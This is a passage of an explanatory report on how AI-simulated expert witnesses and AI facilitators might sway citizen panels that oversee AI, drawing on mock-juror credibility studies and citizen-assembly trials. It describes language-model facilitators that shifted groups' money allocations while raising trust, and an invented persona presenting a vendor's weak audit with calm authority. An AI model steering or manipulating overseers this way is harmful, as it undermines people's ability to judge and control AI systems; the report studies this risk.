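# How simulated expert testimony sways lay bodies that oversee AI

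## What is a simulated expert, and when is a panel's judgment distorted?

A lay oversight body is a group of people without specialist training who judge, or advise on, an AI system or policy at the request of a government, company or other institution. If the organizers draw the members by lot, or choose them to reflect the public, the body is a citizen panel, such as a citizens' jury or citizens' assembly. These panels learn from experts, and a language model can now play the expert in whatever manner its operator picks. A friendly voice and smooth sentences might change what the members conclude even when the evidence stays the same. No known experiment has tested exactly that, so we have to rely on related work, including research on jurors and expert witnesses, studies of citizen panels, and experiments on how AI persuades.

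Snohomish County, Washington, held a panel of this sort in the spring of 2026. According to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, the nonprofit Civic Genius mailed 15,000 letters to random addresses and selected a representative group of 40 residents. *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), from the local radio station KNKX, puts the number at 29. Over three weekends, the residents heard from law and IT professors, leaders of AI companies and a former prime minister of Norway. They learned that the county already used Cora, an AI tool that helps 911 operators decide what to ask callers. One group proposed that the county drop any AI system with an audited error rate above 15 percent, and others wanted a limit closer to 5 percent.

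In this invented example, a second panel of residents meets a year later to review Cora. The chair introduces "Dr. Moss," who appears on a screen, as a safety specialist. Dr. Moss is a language model whose instructions give it a name, a career and a manner. A retired bus driver asks how often the tool gets a heart attack wrong. Dr. Moss thanks him by name, tells him it is the right thing to ask, and reports an audit that found errors in 6 percent of calls. When asked who ran the audit, Dr. Moss explains patiently and fluently that the vendor did. The members like Dr. Moss, and an hour later they vote on whether the county should keep the tool.

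### Why lay people judge AI at all

Much of what that panel must decide is not technical. Whether 6 percent is too many errors depends on what people in the county will accept in exchange for a faster or cheaper service, and an engineer has no special authority on that question. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a forum post from August 2026, bases its case on this distinction. It argues that assemblies are suited to judgments about values and how much risk a society will bear, which do not ordinarily require them to diagnose an urgent technical incident.

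A different argument concerns independence. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators employee-like access to their systems. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, reply that evaluators engaged by the labs, working to risk thresholds the labs define, cannot reassure a rival lab, let alone a rival government. They want a citizens' assembly, independent of both labs and governments, to help set the pace of development. The month before, Landemore, a political theorist, had laid out a longer plan. *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposes a mass consultation through chatbots, then online deliberation with AI facilitators, and finally national assemblies and a global one. Other proposals are narrower. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, suggests a People's AI Constitution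 Council, prompted by the documents labs use to steer their models' behavior. A campaign called Citizens' Track on AI presses for community assemblies within international AI governance.

DemNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* adds that a handful of private firms hold most of the knowledge that oversight requires, and calls the result a democratic deficit. This concentration of knowledge is a reason to have panels, but it is also their main practical difficulty, because members must learn from somebody and the people who know most about a system often have a stake in it. Some panels already use AI tools for part of their work, and using a model to play an expert would be a small extension of that.

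### Speaker, manner and evidence

An AI persona is a character, with a stated identity and manner, that a language model plays when instructed. It becomes a simulated expert when it presents evidence in the role of a specialist. It becomes an AI avatar when its makers give it a visible face or body, usually with a synthetic voice. Dr. Moss fits all three definitions, which would not apply to a plain text box that returned the same audit figures without a name.

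Presentation traits are features of how a speaker delivers evidence, as opposed to what the evidence is. Several of them matter here, and they are easy to blur:

- Warmth is the impression that a speaker is friendly and means well.
- Likability is how pleasant, respectful and friendly listeners find the speaker, which researchers usually measure with rating scales.
- Fluency is how smoothly the message comes out and how easily listeners take it in.
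- Confidence, as a trait of delivery, is how sure the speaker sounds.
- Demeanor is the courtroom word for a witness's visible and audible behavior: gaze, posture, tone, hesitation.

Warmth is separate from competence, the impression that a speaker is skilled and capable. Social psychologists treat the two as the main dimensions along which people judge each other. In *Warmth and Competence on the Witness Stand*, Neal, Guadagno and colleagues (2012) applied these dimensions to expert witnesses, using likability for warmth and knowledge for competence. They filmed actors performing versions of one psychologist's testimony and showed them to mock jurors, research participants who watch trial material and then give ratings or a verdict. The likable version roughly tripled the expert's likability score but barely changed the knowledge score. So listeners can tell warmth from competence, at least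 when asked about each.

Separating delivery from content is harder, as the same experiment shows. The likable expert smiled, held eye contact and said "we," which are matters of delivery. But the script also had this expert call the conclusions "relatively certain," while the unlikable one overstated them. A statement about how certain a conclusion is belongs to the content. An expert who admits that an audit covered only 200 calls and could be off by several points has told the panel something about the audit. The knowledge condition had a similar mixture. The more knowledgeable expert had interviewed the defendant several times, while the less knowledgeable one had done so only once and briefly. A juror who trusted the single interview less was responding to evidence quality, meaning the support that an opinion has in valid methods, relevant skill, data and the agreement of other experts.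 A panel should take evidence quality into account.

### How listeners weigh arguments and cues

The elaboration likelihood model is the most widely used account of when people follow the evidence and when they follow the speaker. Earlier research had found that an expert source sometimes raised agreement, sometimes lowered it and sometimes had no effect. To explain these mixed results, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) proposed in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* that the effect depends on how much the listener thinks about the issue itself. They called this thinking elaboration, the extent to which a person scrutinizes the arguments and relates them to what he or she already knows. It ranges from none to complete, depending on the listener's motivation (whether getting the answer right matters to them) and ability (whether they know enough, can follow the arguments and are free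 from distraction).

When people are both motivated and able to think about a message, persuasion takes what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route and depends on the quality of the arguments. When either motivation or ability is low, it takes the peripheral route, and people are swayed by cues such as an attractive speaker, an impressive title or the number of arguments. A cue may attach a good feeling to the position or let people quickly infer that it is probably right. Petty and Cacioppo compare two students taking a multiple-choice exam. The student who has studied works through each question. The unprepared student may also think quite hard, but about rules unrelated to the subject, such as avoiding a letter that has already come up twice.

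*Complex Scientific Testimony* (Cooper, Bennett and Sukel, 1996) describes a classic experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981). Participants heard a case for compulsory final exams and were told it came from either a Carnegie commission on higher education or a high-school class. Participants whom the exams would not affect relied largely on the source, while those with something at stake relied on the quality of the arguments.

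Panel members look much more like the people with something at stake. They give up weekends, and they know they will have to defend their views to one another. Chaiken (1980) tested nearly this situation in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*. Participants who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the speaker's likability made no difference. If motivation were all that mattered, Dr. Moss's charm should have little effect on the panel.

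A panel's weak point is its ability to judge expert arguments. Petty and Cacioppo hold that a person who badly wants to judge the arguments, but cannot, may have to fall back on cues. Cooper and colleagues tested this with 54 mock jurors and a videotaped trial about whether industrial chemicals had caused a worker's cancer. The worker's expert gave the same evidence in plain language or in heavy jargon, and had either a distinguished career or a modest one. With jargon, 91 percent of jurors sided with the worker when his expert had the distinguished career and 64 percent when he had the modest one. In plain language, the modest expert did somewhat better, though not by a statistically reliable margin. The jargon groups held only 12 and 16 people, so the verdict gap amounts to a few votes. Those jurors' estimates of the chance that the chemicals were to blame are stronger evidence. They put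 it at 96 out of 100 when the expert had the distinguished career and 49 when he had the modest one. They had every reason to try to judge the testimony, but they could not follow it, so they relied on the expert's credentials.

AI evaluation is at least as hard for a lay listener as toxicology, and a panel reviewing a 911 tool will meet error rates, test sets and failure modes within the first hour. But Petty and Cacioppo expect people to return to the arguments if they later become able to follow them and still care, and three weekends give a panel more time to do that than an hour of videotape would. They also expect opinions based on cues to fade sooner, though a recorded vote stands even after the opinion behind it has faded. Careful thought doesn't fully protect a panel either. In their account, a feature such as warmth can act as a cue, but it can also bias the thinking itself, so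 that a member who likes the speaker thinks hard but mostly comes up with reasons to agree.

Relying on a cue can be reasonable. Cues work through learned rules of thumb, and Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015) note that people regard some of these rules as more reliable than others. Credentials bear some relation to being right, as Cooper and colleagues point out, whereas a smile or steady eye contact is weaker evidence that an argument is correct. Even Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), who argued that persuasion works by one route rather than two, credited the two-route models with explaining why a source's expertise matters in some circumstances and not in others.

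The cues that ordinarily indicate a human expert's knowledge can be unreliable in a simulated one. A human specialist's title usually took years to earn, and hesitation may mean that the specialist has reached the limit of their knowledge. Dr. Moss's title required only a line of text, and the operator can make the persona sound equally calm about a strong audit and a worthless one. A stated margin of error is still useful, provided that it comes from the audit and not from an instruction to seem modest.

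### A test for distortion

Distortion is a change in judgment that presentation traits cause while the evidence stays the same. An experiment can measure it by randomly assigning people to one of two versions of a simulated expert's testimony, which differ in manner but contain the same figures, caveats and stated uncertainty. Any difference between the two groups' judgments, beyond chance, is distortion. Someone has to check the transcripts, because a model instructed to be warm may also soften a caveat, which would change the evidence.

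To test whether warmth damages a panel's judgment, the experimenter needs both strong and weak evidence, each in a warm and a cold version. All the figures in the table below are invented. The strong evidence is an independent audit of several thousand calls, the weak evidence is a vendor's test of sixty calls, and 100 people see each version.

| Evidence | Delivery | Rating of the speaker (1–10) | Weight given to the evidence (0–100) | Votes to keep the tool (of 100) |
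|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Warm | 8 | 75 | 80 |
| Strong | Cold | 5 | 70 | 78 |
| Weak | Warm | 8 | 55 | 52 |
| Weak | Cold | 5 | 35 | 30 |

Warmth moves two votes when the evidence is strong and 22 when it is weak. The gap between votes for strong and weak evidence is 48 with the cold expert but only 28 with the warm one, so warmth makes these imaginary panelists worse at telling the two apart. If warmth had instead made them listen more closely, the gap would have widened. Delivery would still have changed the votes, but in a way that a panel might welcome.

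The three columns of results show different outcomes, which studies often conflate. The first, the rating of the speaker, rises by three points whatever the evidence, which is harmless by itself. Distortion starts to matter in the second, the weight given to the evidence. The third is the decision, which affects the county. A change in one outcome need not change the next. In the experiment by Neal and colleagues, the expert's manner changed ratings of credibility but not agreement with the testimony or the sentence that jurors favored. A finding that people trust a warm AI more therefore applies, on its own, only to the rating of the speaker.

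Whether a shift in votes changes the decision also depends on the voting rule. Under a simple majority, the warm delivery in the invented example turns the weak case from a rejection into an approval. Under the 80 percent threshold that the Snohomish panel used, the weak case fails either way, but the strong case flips on two votes. Margins that thin do occur. KNKX reports that a recommendation in Snohomish against using AI to replace whole departments or classes of job fell short with 79 percent.

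## How do citizen panels get their evidence, and where does AI already supply it?

Most members of a citizen panel arrive knowing little about the subject, and much of what they learn comes from witnesses. In *Experts and evidence in deliberation*, Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues (2020) studied three citizens' juries on onshore wind farms, which met in Scottish towns in the autumn and winter of 2013–14 and had 47 members in all. They interviewed all seven witnesses and compared the juries with nine other projects on energy and the environment. They note that earlier research found that the information members receive influences their opinions more than anything else in the process. If a speaker's manner distorts a panel's judgment, it is most likely to do so in the witness sessions.

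### Who picks the witnesses

Roberts and colleagues rank the ways of choosing witnesses by how much say the panel's members get. The least desirable is for the body that commissioned the panel to recommend the witnesses. An oversight board can recommend them instead, or the members can set the criteria or choose from a list of people willing to appear. The most desirable is for the members to name the people they want to hear, though newcomers to a subject may not know what they need to ask about and may pick witnesses who share their existing views.

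Most real panels are near the bottom of the ranking. In all the projects that Roberts and colleagues examined, the organizers or their board chose at least the first round of witnesses, largely for lack of time and money. Longer panels sometimes let their members choose later witnesses. In Adelaide, a 50-person jury on nuclear power and waste chose witnesses from a list of 85 who had sent submissions to a royal commission.

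Willing experts are also hard to find. The Scottish organizers approached 25 people to get seven witnesses, and had to use a member of their own board as one of the seven because they could find nobody else. A Canadian project approached 34 people to get seven. None of the projects paid witnesses for their time. The Scottish organizers invited several women, but none could come, so the jurors heard only men.

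A simulated expert would be available every Saturday, which is much of its appeal. But the organizers would be choosing a model, a set of documents and a manner of speaking instead of a person with a record that others can look up. Unless the organizers let panel members see and change those choices, the panel would have less control over its witnesses than the Adelaide jurors had.

### What members do with a witness

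On the first Saturday, each Scottish jury heard five witnesses. One gave neutral background, two spoke in favor of wind farms and two spoke against them. Each spoke for 10 to 15 minutes, and a facilitator then ran about 20 minutes of questions. The organizers collected leftover questions, which the witnesses answered by email before the second Saturday, two or three weeks later. The jurors also took home a handbook. On the second Saturday, the jurors deliberated without the witnesses present. Two of the organizers acted as information officers, who could look up what a witness had said if a misunderstanding began to affect the discussion.

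The witnesses told interviewers they worried that charisma would affect how jurors took in the information, and one complained that industry could afford "slick presentations" that voluntary groups could not match. Roberts and colleagues report that differences in presence, storytelling and delivery did affect how jurors received the information and how truthful they thought it was. But researchers who watched the juries saw jurors use their questions mainly to learn facts and clear up confusion, not to react emotionally.

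Neither observation measures distortion, because the witnesses differed in both what they said and how they said it. We can't tell from these juries whether a juror believed a witness because he spoke well or because he had the better argument.

The Scottish case does show that the jurors had little protection against a persuasive speaker. The organizers asked for slides in advance, but no witness sent any. The written brief did not explicitly ask for references, and few witnesses offered links to their sources. Some made unsupported claims and faced no consequences. When the interviewers asked what good evidence was, the witnesses talked mostly about good communication. The main check was the jurors' own questioning, and courtroom research has tested more directly how well questioning protects listeners.

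Jurors also judged a witness's truthfulness partly by how well he answered questions, especially when answers conflicted or the science was uncertain. This may be a fair test of a human expert, but a language model can answer almost any question smoothly, so a simulated expert would pass nearly every time.

The Irish Citizens' Assembly of 2016–2018 provides a larger record of how experts affect a panel. Its 99 members considered abortion, climate change and other national questions, usually hearing three to five experts on one aspect of an issue. They then talked privately at round tables, and each table drew up questions to put to the experts in a public session. The recorded sessions total more than 380,000 words and include 64 expert talks and 24 question sessions. Software can sort such transcripts into topics by finding words that tend to occur together, so researchers can compare the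 share of a talk spent on a topic with the share of later questioning about it.

The topics of expert talks were clearly related to the topics of the question sessions that followed. When an expert spent almost an entire talk on one topic, that topic was likely to fill about half of a subsequent question session. Opening addresses and procedural items had no comparable effect. Members picked up the main topics of female experts less than those of male experts, although only 23 of the 64 talks were by women.

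This finding concerns what members discuss, and they can spend an hour on an expert's topic and still reject the expert's conclusion. Part of the overlap may also come from the organizers' program, which set each session's topic. The men and women gave different talks, so the difference between them is not strictly a distortion, but it does suggest that a panel's attention depends partly on who is speaking. The makers of an AI avatar choose its apparent sex, age and voice, so they could affect which topics a panel takes up before the avatar has presented any evidence.

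### A panel without a live expert

Organizers might do without human witnesses if they are scarce and their manner is hard to control. *We dropped the expert Q&A from half our workshops. It barely mattered* describes a randomized test of a similar approach. Nesta, a British research and innovation foundation, ran 36 workshops on AI in public services with 280 participants who broadly reflected the UK population. Everyone learned about the subject from nine short animated videos. Nesta had made the videos with experts and sent them out for an independent check of balance and accuracy. Half of the workshops also included a live question session with an independent AI expert. The facilitators, materials and platform were the same across all the workshops.

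The live session made almost no difference. Participants rated the quality of deliberation at about 4.76 out of 5 with or without it, and they judged the process about equally effective. On five statements covering matters such as trust, knowledge and comfort with AI in the public sector, their average rose by 0.39 points on a five-point scale either way. Enjoyment was 0.20 points higher with the expert, on a scale that ran up to 10, but a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about 27 percent of the time if the live session had no effect (p = .27).

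Nesta offers a sensible explanation. Its staff had extensively researched what participants would want to ask, and the experts' videos had answered many of those questions before the workshops began. Videos prepared this way could help an organizer whose speaker cancels the day before.

The two groups may not have been equally well informed. Nesta says it did not measure whether participants ended up knowing more or reasoning better. One of the attitude statements concerned knowledge, but it measured only how informed participants felt. Suppose two groups of residents reviewed Cora, the 911 tool, and only the second could question a live expert. Both groups might end up equally comfortable with the tool, even though only the second had learned, because somebody asked, that the vendor ran its own audit. Nesta's measures would show no difference between them.

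There are also statistical reasons for caution. When scores are already near the top of a scale, a live expert has little room to raise them. People in the same workshop influence one another, so 280 participants in 36 groups provide less information than 280 people tested separately. Nesta's analysis allowed for this grouping, but Nesta accepts that the study may have been too small to detect a real effect. A p-value of .27 doesn't show that two formats are equivalent. To show that, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that the data rule out a difference that large or larger.

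The experiment also could not test the effect of delivery, because everybody watched the same videos. Unusually warm or confident narration would have influenced both halves of the sample equally, so comparing them would not have revealed its effect. Replacing live witnesses with a recording treats every panel equally, but it also exposes them all to the same style of delivery.

### Stakeholders, documents and pictures

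Organizers already use AI in many parts of public participation. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026) summarizes a joint study with the OECD that sorted 50 cases from 22 countries into nine types of use. The most common are analyzing large numbers of comments, answering questions through chatbots and translating. The nine types include simulation and "information development," but none specifically covers AI that testifies as an expert.

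The three uses of AI closest to testimony differ in what members are asked to believe. A persona that voices a stakeholder, such as a shopkeeper affected by a new policy, offers a point of view, and members can check it by asking real shopkeepers. A chatbot that retrieves expert material passes on someone else's evidence, and members can compare its answer with the original. A persona that poses as an expert, like the invented Dr. Moss, presents evidence under a title nobody earned, and members can check its claims only if the organizers give them the sources.

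Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, built a tool that generates stakeholder personas and tried it in a three-day student assembly on making a university campus more sustainable. They had watched students at an earlier assembly struggle to role-play people unlike themselves. The 19 delegates were volunteers rather than people chosen by lot, so most already cared about the subject, and none were university staff. In a one-hour session, the delegates spent the first half hour in small groups, drafting questions for a panel of human experts while the software transcribed the discussion. From the transcript and a short description of the assembly, the language model then generated three personas of people whom the decisions might affect, each with a job, an income, a political leaning and a life story. The group picked one persona and read its objections, the points it said the discussion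 had missed and, if the facilitator wished, a question it would ask.

The personas affected what the human experts would hear. Several personas were local business owners worried about costs, and delegates went on to recommend questions about how the university's policies affect small businesses. The delegates rated the tool highest for prompting discussion of missing perspectives (6.16 on average) and lower for the questions it wrote (5.42), which some found too general. Their empathy for people with other views on sustainability also rose that day, but Fulay and Roy do not credit the tool with this, because the delegates had been talking to each other all day and there was no comparison group.

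The delegates disagreed about the personas' life stories. One said that a persona's background helped to "represent a sort of real person that has a real problem." Another feared that the tool could become a poor substitute for inviting people with different views, and wanted it to list the missing points without inventing people. This disagreement is close to the question of distortion, because a point about small-business costs is equally strong with or without a fictional shopkeeper attached. An experiment could give one group only the list of missing points and another the life story, but Fulay and Roy did not make that comparison.

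At the University of Wuppertal in Germany, political scientists and computer scientists built a chatbot that answers panel members' questions. For each panel, they fill a database with material from the experts, and a language model uses it to write the answers. The university's *Working for more political participation* (2025) gives two reasons for the project: some members are too shy to question an expert in front of an audience, and an expert's way of presenting can affect members' understanding and attitudes. The team hoped that a chatbot answering in simple language would help with both. It supplements the usual talks and does not replace anyone.

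Blank (2026), in *Testing an AI Chatbot in a Citizens’ Assembly*, describes the first trial, held in a mid-sized town in North Rhine-Westphalia where a panel was discussing how to encourage democratic participation. Members could consult the chatbot whenever they liked. The researchers observed the whole process, surveyed members before, during and after it, and interviewed some of them. Blank presented the work at a conference in September 2026, but the published abstract gives only the design and research questions, and no later results are known. The town was probably Moers. *‘That's exactly what we need’* (2026) reports that 46 residents met there for four days in November 2025 to discuss the same subject, in cooperation with the Wuppertal institute.

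The chatbot design is promising for a panel that worries about being swayed by a witness's charm. A member who was taken with a witness can later reread the content in plain words, without the witness's delivery. But the chatbot's own manner may sway members too, and it may drop caveats when it simplifies the expert's material. The University of Wuppertal's project description, *Artificial intelligence and citizens' councils*, lists distorted knowledge and possible influence on users among the problems to study. It would be especially useful to know whether members believed the chatbot more or less than the experts it drew on.

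*Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) describes a citizen jury in Brussels, where about 20 residents considered an imagined AI system that would decide who gets electricity during a brownout, a partial loss of power. The organizers used speculative stories and AI-generated images to help jurors picture the system. Human witnesses supplied the expertise. An outside firm recruited and briefed these witnesses, and the researchers had a say in who was chosen.

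Pop Stefanija and Heyman conclude that the jury gave non-experts a real hearing but narrowed the problem they could discuss. They criticize the method as a whole and did not test what the pictures contributed. A picture of a family sitting in the dark may help members understand what a brownout means, but it may also make that family's claim to electricity seem stronger than the claims of people who weren't pictured.

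### Facilitators that shift a decision

AI can also manage the conversation in which panel members weigh evidence. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, tested this with 879 people, who worked in groups of three to divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. In each of three rounds, participants saw three charities and privately chose how to split money among them. They then discussed the split by text for five minutes and chose again. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence on the final payout, which gave everyone a reason to seek agreement.

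The first study, with 204 people, compared three language models as facilitators. The second, with 675 people, used one model and compared two sets of instructions for it against having no facilitator. One set had the facilitator mainly summarize, and the other had it step in when it detected a problem, such as people agreeing without giving reasons. Neither set improved agreement significantly, though most groups agreed so closely anyway that there was little room to improve.

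But groups with a facilitator divided the money differently. Compared with groups that had none, they gave the Global Fund for Women a share 5.5 percentage points smaller with the facilitator that stepped in, and 3.8 points smaller with the summarizer. Parisi and colleagues read the transcripts and found a likely explanation: the facilitators kept repeating splits that participants had proposed, including unusual ones, which turned passing suggestions into starting points for the whole group. The summarizer wrote about 186 words in a typical round, more than the three participants combined.

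Participants preferred having a facilitator, and they reported more trust in the process in the conditions where facilitators shifted allocations. Many said the facilitator made the discussion more inclusive, although the balance of who spoke had not improved. The people who cared most about the outcome were the least likely to prefer having no facilitator, which is relevant to citizen panels because their members tend to care a good deal about the outcome.

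Parisi and colleagues call the analysis of individual charities exploratory, meaning that they had not designed the study around it. With nine charities and two facilitators, one or two differences might appear by chance, but chance is a hard way to explain the result for the Global Fund for Women, where the p-value was below .001. Whether the result would hold over three weekends is less certain, since a group has little time in five minutes to notice that it has drifted. The study also does not show that trust caused the shift. The facilitators changed which proposals people saw again, and that difference in content could account for the whole effect. Panel organizers can conclude from the study that a satisfaction survey will not reveal whether an AI steered the result.

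### Simulated deliberations and simulated experts

Some researchers have language models play the panel members as well. One proposed use is to let facilitators practice on a simulated group before they meet a real one. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) examined 1,980 discussions among five AI agents on 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had considered, to find out whether the agents reasoned together or only sounded as if they did.

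To measure this, Flechtner used the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for human assemblies. Each participant rates a list of considerations, such as "wind farms spoil the landscape," and ranks a few policies. For each pair of participants, researchers calculate the correlation between their ratings and the correlation between their rankings, then take the gap between the two numbers. The index is 1 minus twice the average gap. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.8 but their rankings at only 0.3, the gap is 0.5 and the pair scores 0. If both correlations were 0.8, the pair would score 1. Two people who disagree can also score 1 if they disagree about the policies as much as they do about the considerations.

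The AI groups matched human groups on respect, justification and engagement with other speakers, but their gains on the index were small and came mostly on the more tractable questions, not the ethically contested ones. They began with about a third of the diversity of views found in human assemblies. The agents' views moved further apart as they deliberated, whereas people's views usually move closer together. Giving the agents different personas did not produce the human pattern.

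Flechtner concludes that language models can support human reasoning on such questions but should not count as deliberators themselves. His results also matter for panels that might use simulated experts. Human panels try to balance their witnesses, as the Scottish juries did with two for and two against. An organizer could create five personas with different names, faces and opinions, all running on the same model. If that model's range of views is as narrow as it was in Flechtner's groups, the panel would hear less disagreement than the line-up suggests, and the personas' politeness would make this harder to notice.

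No known experiment has yet varied a simulated expert's manner before a real panel. The closest test of an AI adviser's warmth is *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), which asked 407 people to decide individually whether a fictional city should approve a budget for the risks of a flood-barrier project. Participants first read a recommendation from human experts, then talked to a chatbot that argued against it in either a warm or a neutral tone. The chatbot drew on the same prepared arguments in both cases, a control that the studies of real panels lack. But it was introduced as an assistant familiar with the project, not as an expert, and participants never had to defend their decision to anyone else.

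## Do jurors give more weight to likable experts?

Since 2009, psychologists have had people play the same expert witness in a likable and an unlikable way, then compared how mock jurors respond. Jurors give clearly less weight to a rude, conceited expert, even when his evidence is strong, but nobody has shown that extra charm helps an expert who is already pleasant. Likability has not detectably changed the sentences that jurors choose.

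### Measuring likability and acting it

Most of these experiments use the Witness Credibility Scale, which came out of the laboratory of Stanley Brodsky, a psychologist at the University of Alabama. After watching a witness, a mock juror rates him or her on 20 pairs of opposite adjectives, such as "unkind" and "kind," from 1 to 10. The pairs form four groups of five. *Words Matter*, a study that adapted the scale for attorneys, lists the favorable adjective in each pair:

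- Knowledge: informed, logical, educated, wise, scientific.
- Trustworthiness: trustworthy, truthful, dependable, honest, reliable.
- Confidence: confident, articulate, relaxed, poised, self-assured.
- Likability: friendly, respectful, kind, well-mannered, pleasant.

Each group of items gives a score from 5 to 50, and the four scores add up to a credibility score of at most 200. The groups may not measure separate qualities. *Greater Knowledge Enhances Complainant Credibility and Increases Jury Convictions* reports that when jurors rated lay witnesses, all the items seemed to measure one general impression. The total is also awkward for research on likability, because a quarter of it is likability ratings. An expert who only smiles more will get a higher credibility score, even if nobody believes more of the testimony.

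The Alabama researchers wrote lists of behaviors for a likable and an unlikable version of an expert. The likable expert smiles, makes eye contact, offers modest conclusions and avoids jargon. Neal and colleagues also used the first three behaviors. The unlikable expert uses plenty of jargon and refers to people as "the client" or "the defendant." For the first experiment, two bearded men rehearsed both versions with feedback. A pilot audience then rated each man as much more likable in the likable version than in the unlikable one.

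The experiments all use nearly the same story. A court has convicted a man of murder, and a psychologist testifies that the man is likely to be violent again. The mock jurors say whether they favor death or life in prison, so siding with the expert generally means favoring death.

### The Alabama experiments

Brodsky's group ran the first of these experiments in 2009 with 210 psychology students. They left the likability items out of the credibility score so that likability would not count as credibility. On the other 15 items, the likable expert scored 120 out of 150 and the unlikable one 112. Nearly all of the difference came from trustworthiness, where the scores were 38 and 30 out of 50. Ratings of knowledge and confidence barely differed. The students thought the friendlier man was more honest and reliable, though a smile and steady eye contact are not enough to support that inference.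 Their sentencing preferences did not differ reliably between the two experts.

Neal and colleagues varied the expert's likability, knowledge and sex. They recruited 290 students and analyzed the 265 who did not rule out the death penalty. On a 10-point version of the credibility score, the likable experts averaged 7.9 and the unlikable ones 6.5. The more knowledgeable experts averaged 7.5 and the less knowledgeable ones 6.9, a gap less than half as large. On these figures, likability appears to matter more than knowledge.

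But Neal and colleagues included the likability items in their total score. Younan and Martire (2021), in *Likeability and Expert Persuasion*, later showed the male expert's videos to other people, who rated the likable version about 3.5 points higher on the average likability item. Those items make up a quarter of the scale, so a difference of that size would raise the total score by about 0.9 points, or about 60 percent of the gap Neal and colleagues found. Likability probably made the expert more believable, but by much less than the raw difference in scores.

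In the same experiment, being unlikable hurt the woman's credibility more than the man's. Jurors rated the two about equally credible when both were likable, but when both were unlikable, they rated her at 6.3 and him at 6.7. They also estimated the chance of future violence at 66 percent after hearing her and 73 percent after hearing him, although the testimony was the same. The woman fared worse in the less knowledgeable version too, and the gap in credibility was widest when the experts were neither likable nor knowledgeable (5.9 against 6.5). Neal and colleagues suggest that people expect warmth from women and react badly when a woman in a role they associate with men doesn't show it.

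This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Jurors also tended to agree less with the woman when she was likable, though that difference could more easily be chance (p = .09). Only one man and one woman played the experts, so the jurors may have been reacting to something about those two people. The finding still matters to anyone choosing a voice for an AI avatar, because an abrupt manner may reduce agreement with a female-sounding expert more than with a male-sounding one.

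Parrott, Neal and colleagues (2015), in *Differences in Expert Witness Knowledge*, varied only the expert's knowledge and tried to hold likability constant. Real forensic psychologists played the experts, and the final sample was 136 students, four-fifths of them women. To the researchers' surprise, the students liked the less knowledgeable expert more, by 39.6 to 35.6 out of 50. One possible reason is that the more knowledgeable expert sounded arrogant when delivering the scripted line "as far as I know I've never been wrong." The difference in likability missed the strictest of the researchers' statistical thresholds, so the result needs repeating.

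The expert's knowledge made no reliable difference to the sentence and little difference to how much jurors agreed with the expert. In Parrott and colleagues' preprint, jurors put the chance of future violence at 77 percent on average after hearing the more knowledgeable expert and 75 percent after hearing the other. Parrott and colleagues suspect that jurors assume anyone a court accepts as an expert knows enough, and do not look much further. A panel might make the same assumption about a speaker whom the chair introduces as a specialist.

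A human expert may find it hard to mention impressive credentials without seeming to boast. The operator of a simulated expert like Dr. Moss can have the chair read them out and make the persona sound modest about them.

### When the quality of the evidence varies too

Younan and Martire had two objections to the earlier work. Jurors had learned little about the quality of the expert's opinion beyond a few facts such as years of experience, so likability may have stood out because they had little else to judge by. The likable expert had also admitted more uncertainty, so the evidence differed as well as the likability.

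To give jurors more to judge, Younan and Martire used the ExPEx framework from Martire, Edmond and Navarro (2020), *Exploring juror evaluations of expert opinions using the expert persuasion expectancy framework*. It lists eight attributes that bear logically on whether an expert opinion deserves belief. They kept the Alabama testimony and added three pages in which the lawyers recall the expert, so that jurors heard about all eight. They wrote a strong and a weak version of each attribute.

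| Attribute | Question | Strong version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | Does the field support opinions like this one? | Uses a validated method for assessing risk | Uses unvalidated judgment and an altered method |
| Field | Does the expert have relevant training? | PhD, educated at Yale | States no educational credentials |
| Specialty | Does the expert have experience with this particular task? | 14 years of assessing violence risk | None |
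| Ability | Is this expert usually right? | Accuracy of 90 to 94 percent | Never tested, but claims to be highly proficient |
| Opinion | Is the opinion clear, with its limits stated? | Says that risk assessments can be wrong | Mentions no limits |
| Support | What evidence does the opinion rest on? | 15 hours of interviews and other records | One 30-minute interview |
| Consistency | Do other experts agree? | Independent specialists checked it | A law enforcement official on the case checked it |
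| Trustworthiness | Is the expert fair and honest? | Testifies equally for both sides | Works mostly for the prosecution and already knew the defendant |

A panel could ask the same eight questions about an audit of Cora, the 911 tool. Real listeners seldom get all the answers. In *Auditing the logical sufficiency of expert evidence*, Martire and van Golde (2026) examined the reports and testimony of 11 experts in an Australian murder case that ended in a conviction in 2013. Only three of the experts gave any information about their own accuracy, and only one about whether other experts agreed. Younan and Martire's jurors were therefore unusually well informed, so likability should have mattered less.

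Likability is not one of the framework's eight attributes, though an expert's manner can occasionally be evidence for one of them. Martire (2023), in *In What Way Are You Qualified?*, explains the framework through Mona Lisa Vito, the car expert in the film *My Cousin Vinny*. Vito glares at the defense lawyer, who is also her fiancé, and tells the court that she hates him. Martire argues that this hostility makes her more convincing because it shows that she isn't trying to help his side. Rudeness to everyone would not show this, because the audience has to see whom the expert is angry with and why.

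Younan and Martire ran two studies. In the first, 218 Americans recruited online each read one of four transcripts, so they could judge the expert's likability only from the words. The likable expert said "of course" when asked to repeat something and praised other people's work, while the unlikable one called questions redundant and praised himself. Readers rated the expert's credibility, the value of the testimony and the weight they gave it, each from 0 to 100. The persuasiveness score is the average of these three ratings, none of which measured how friendly the expert seemed.

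The second study, with 238 people, used the Alabama videos for the likable and unlikable versions, followed by the extra written pages. It also added a neutral version, a transcript stripped of cues in either direction. These are the average persuasiveness scores:

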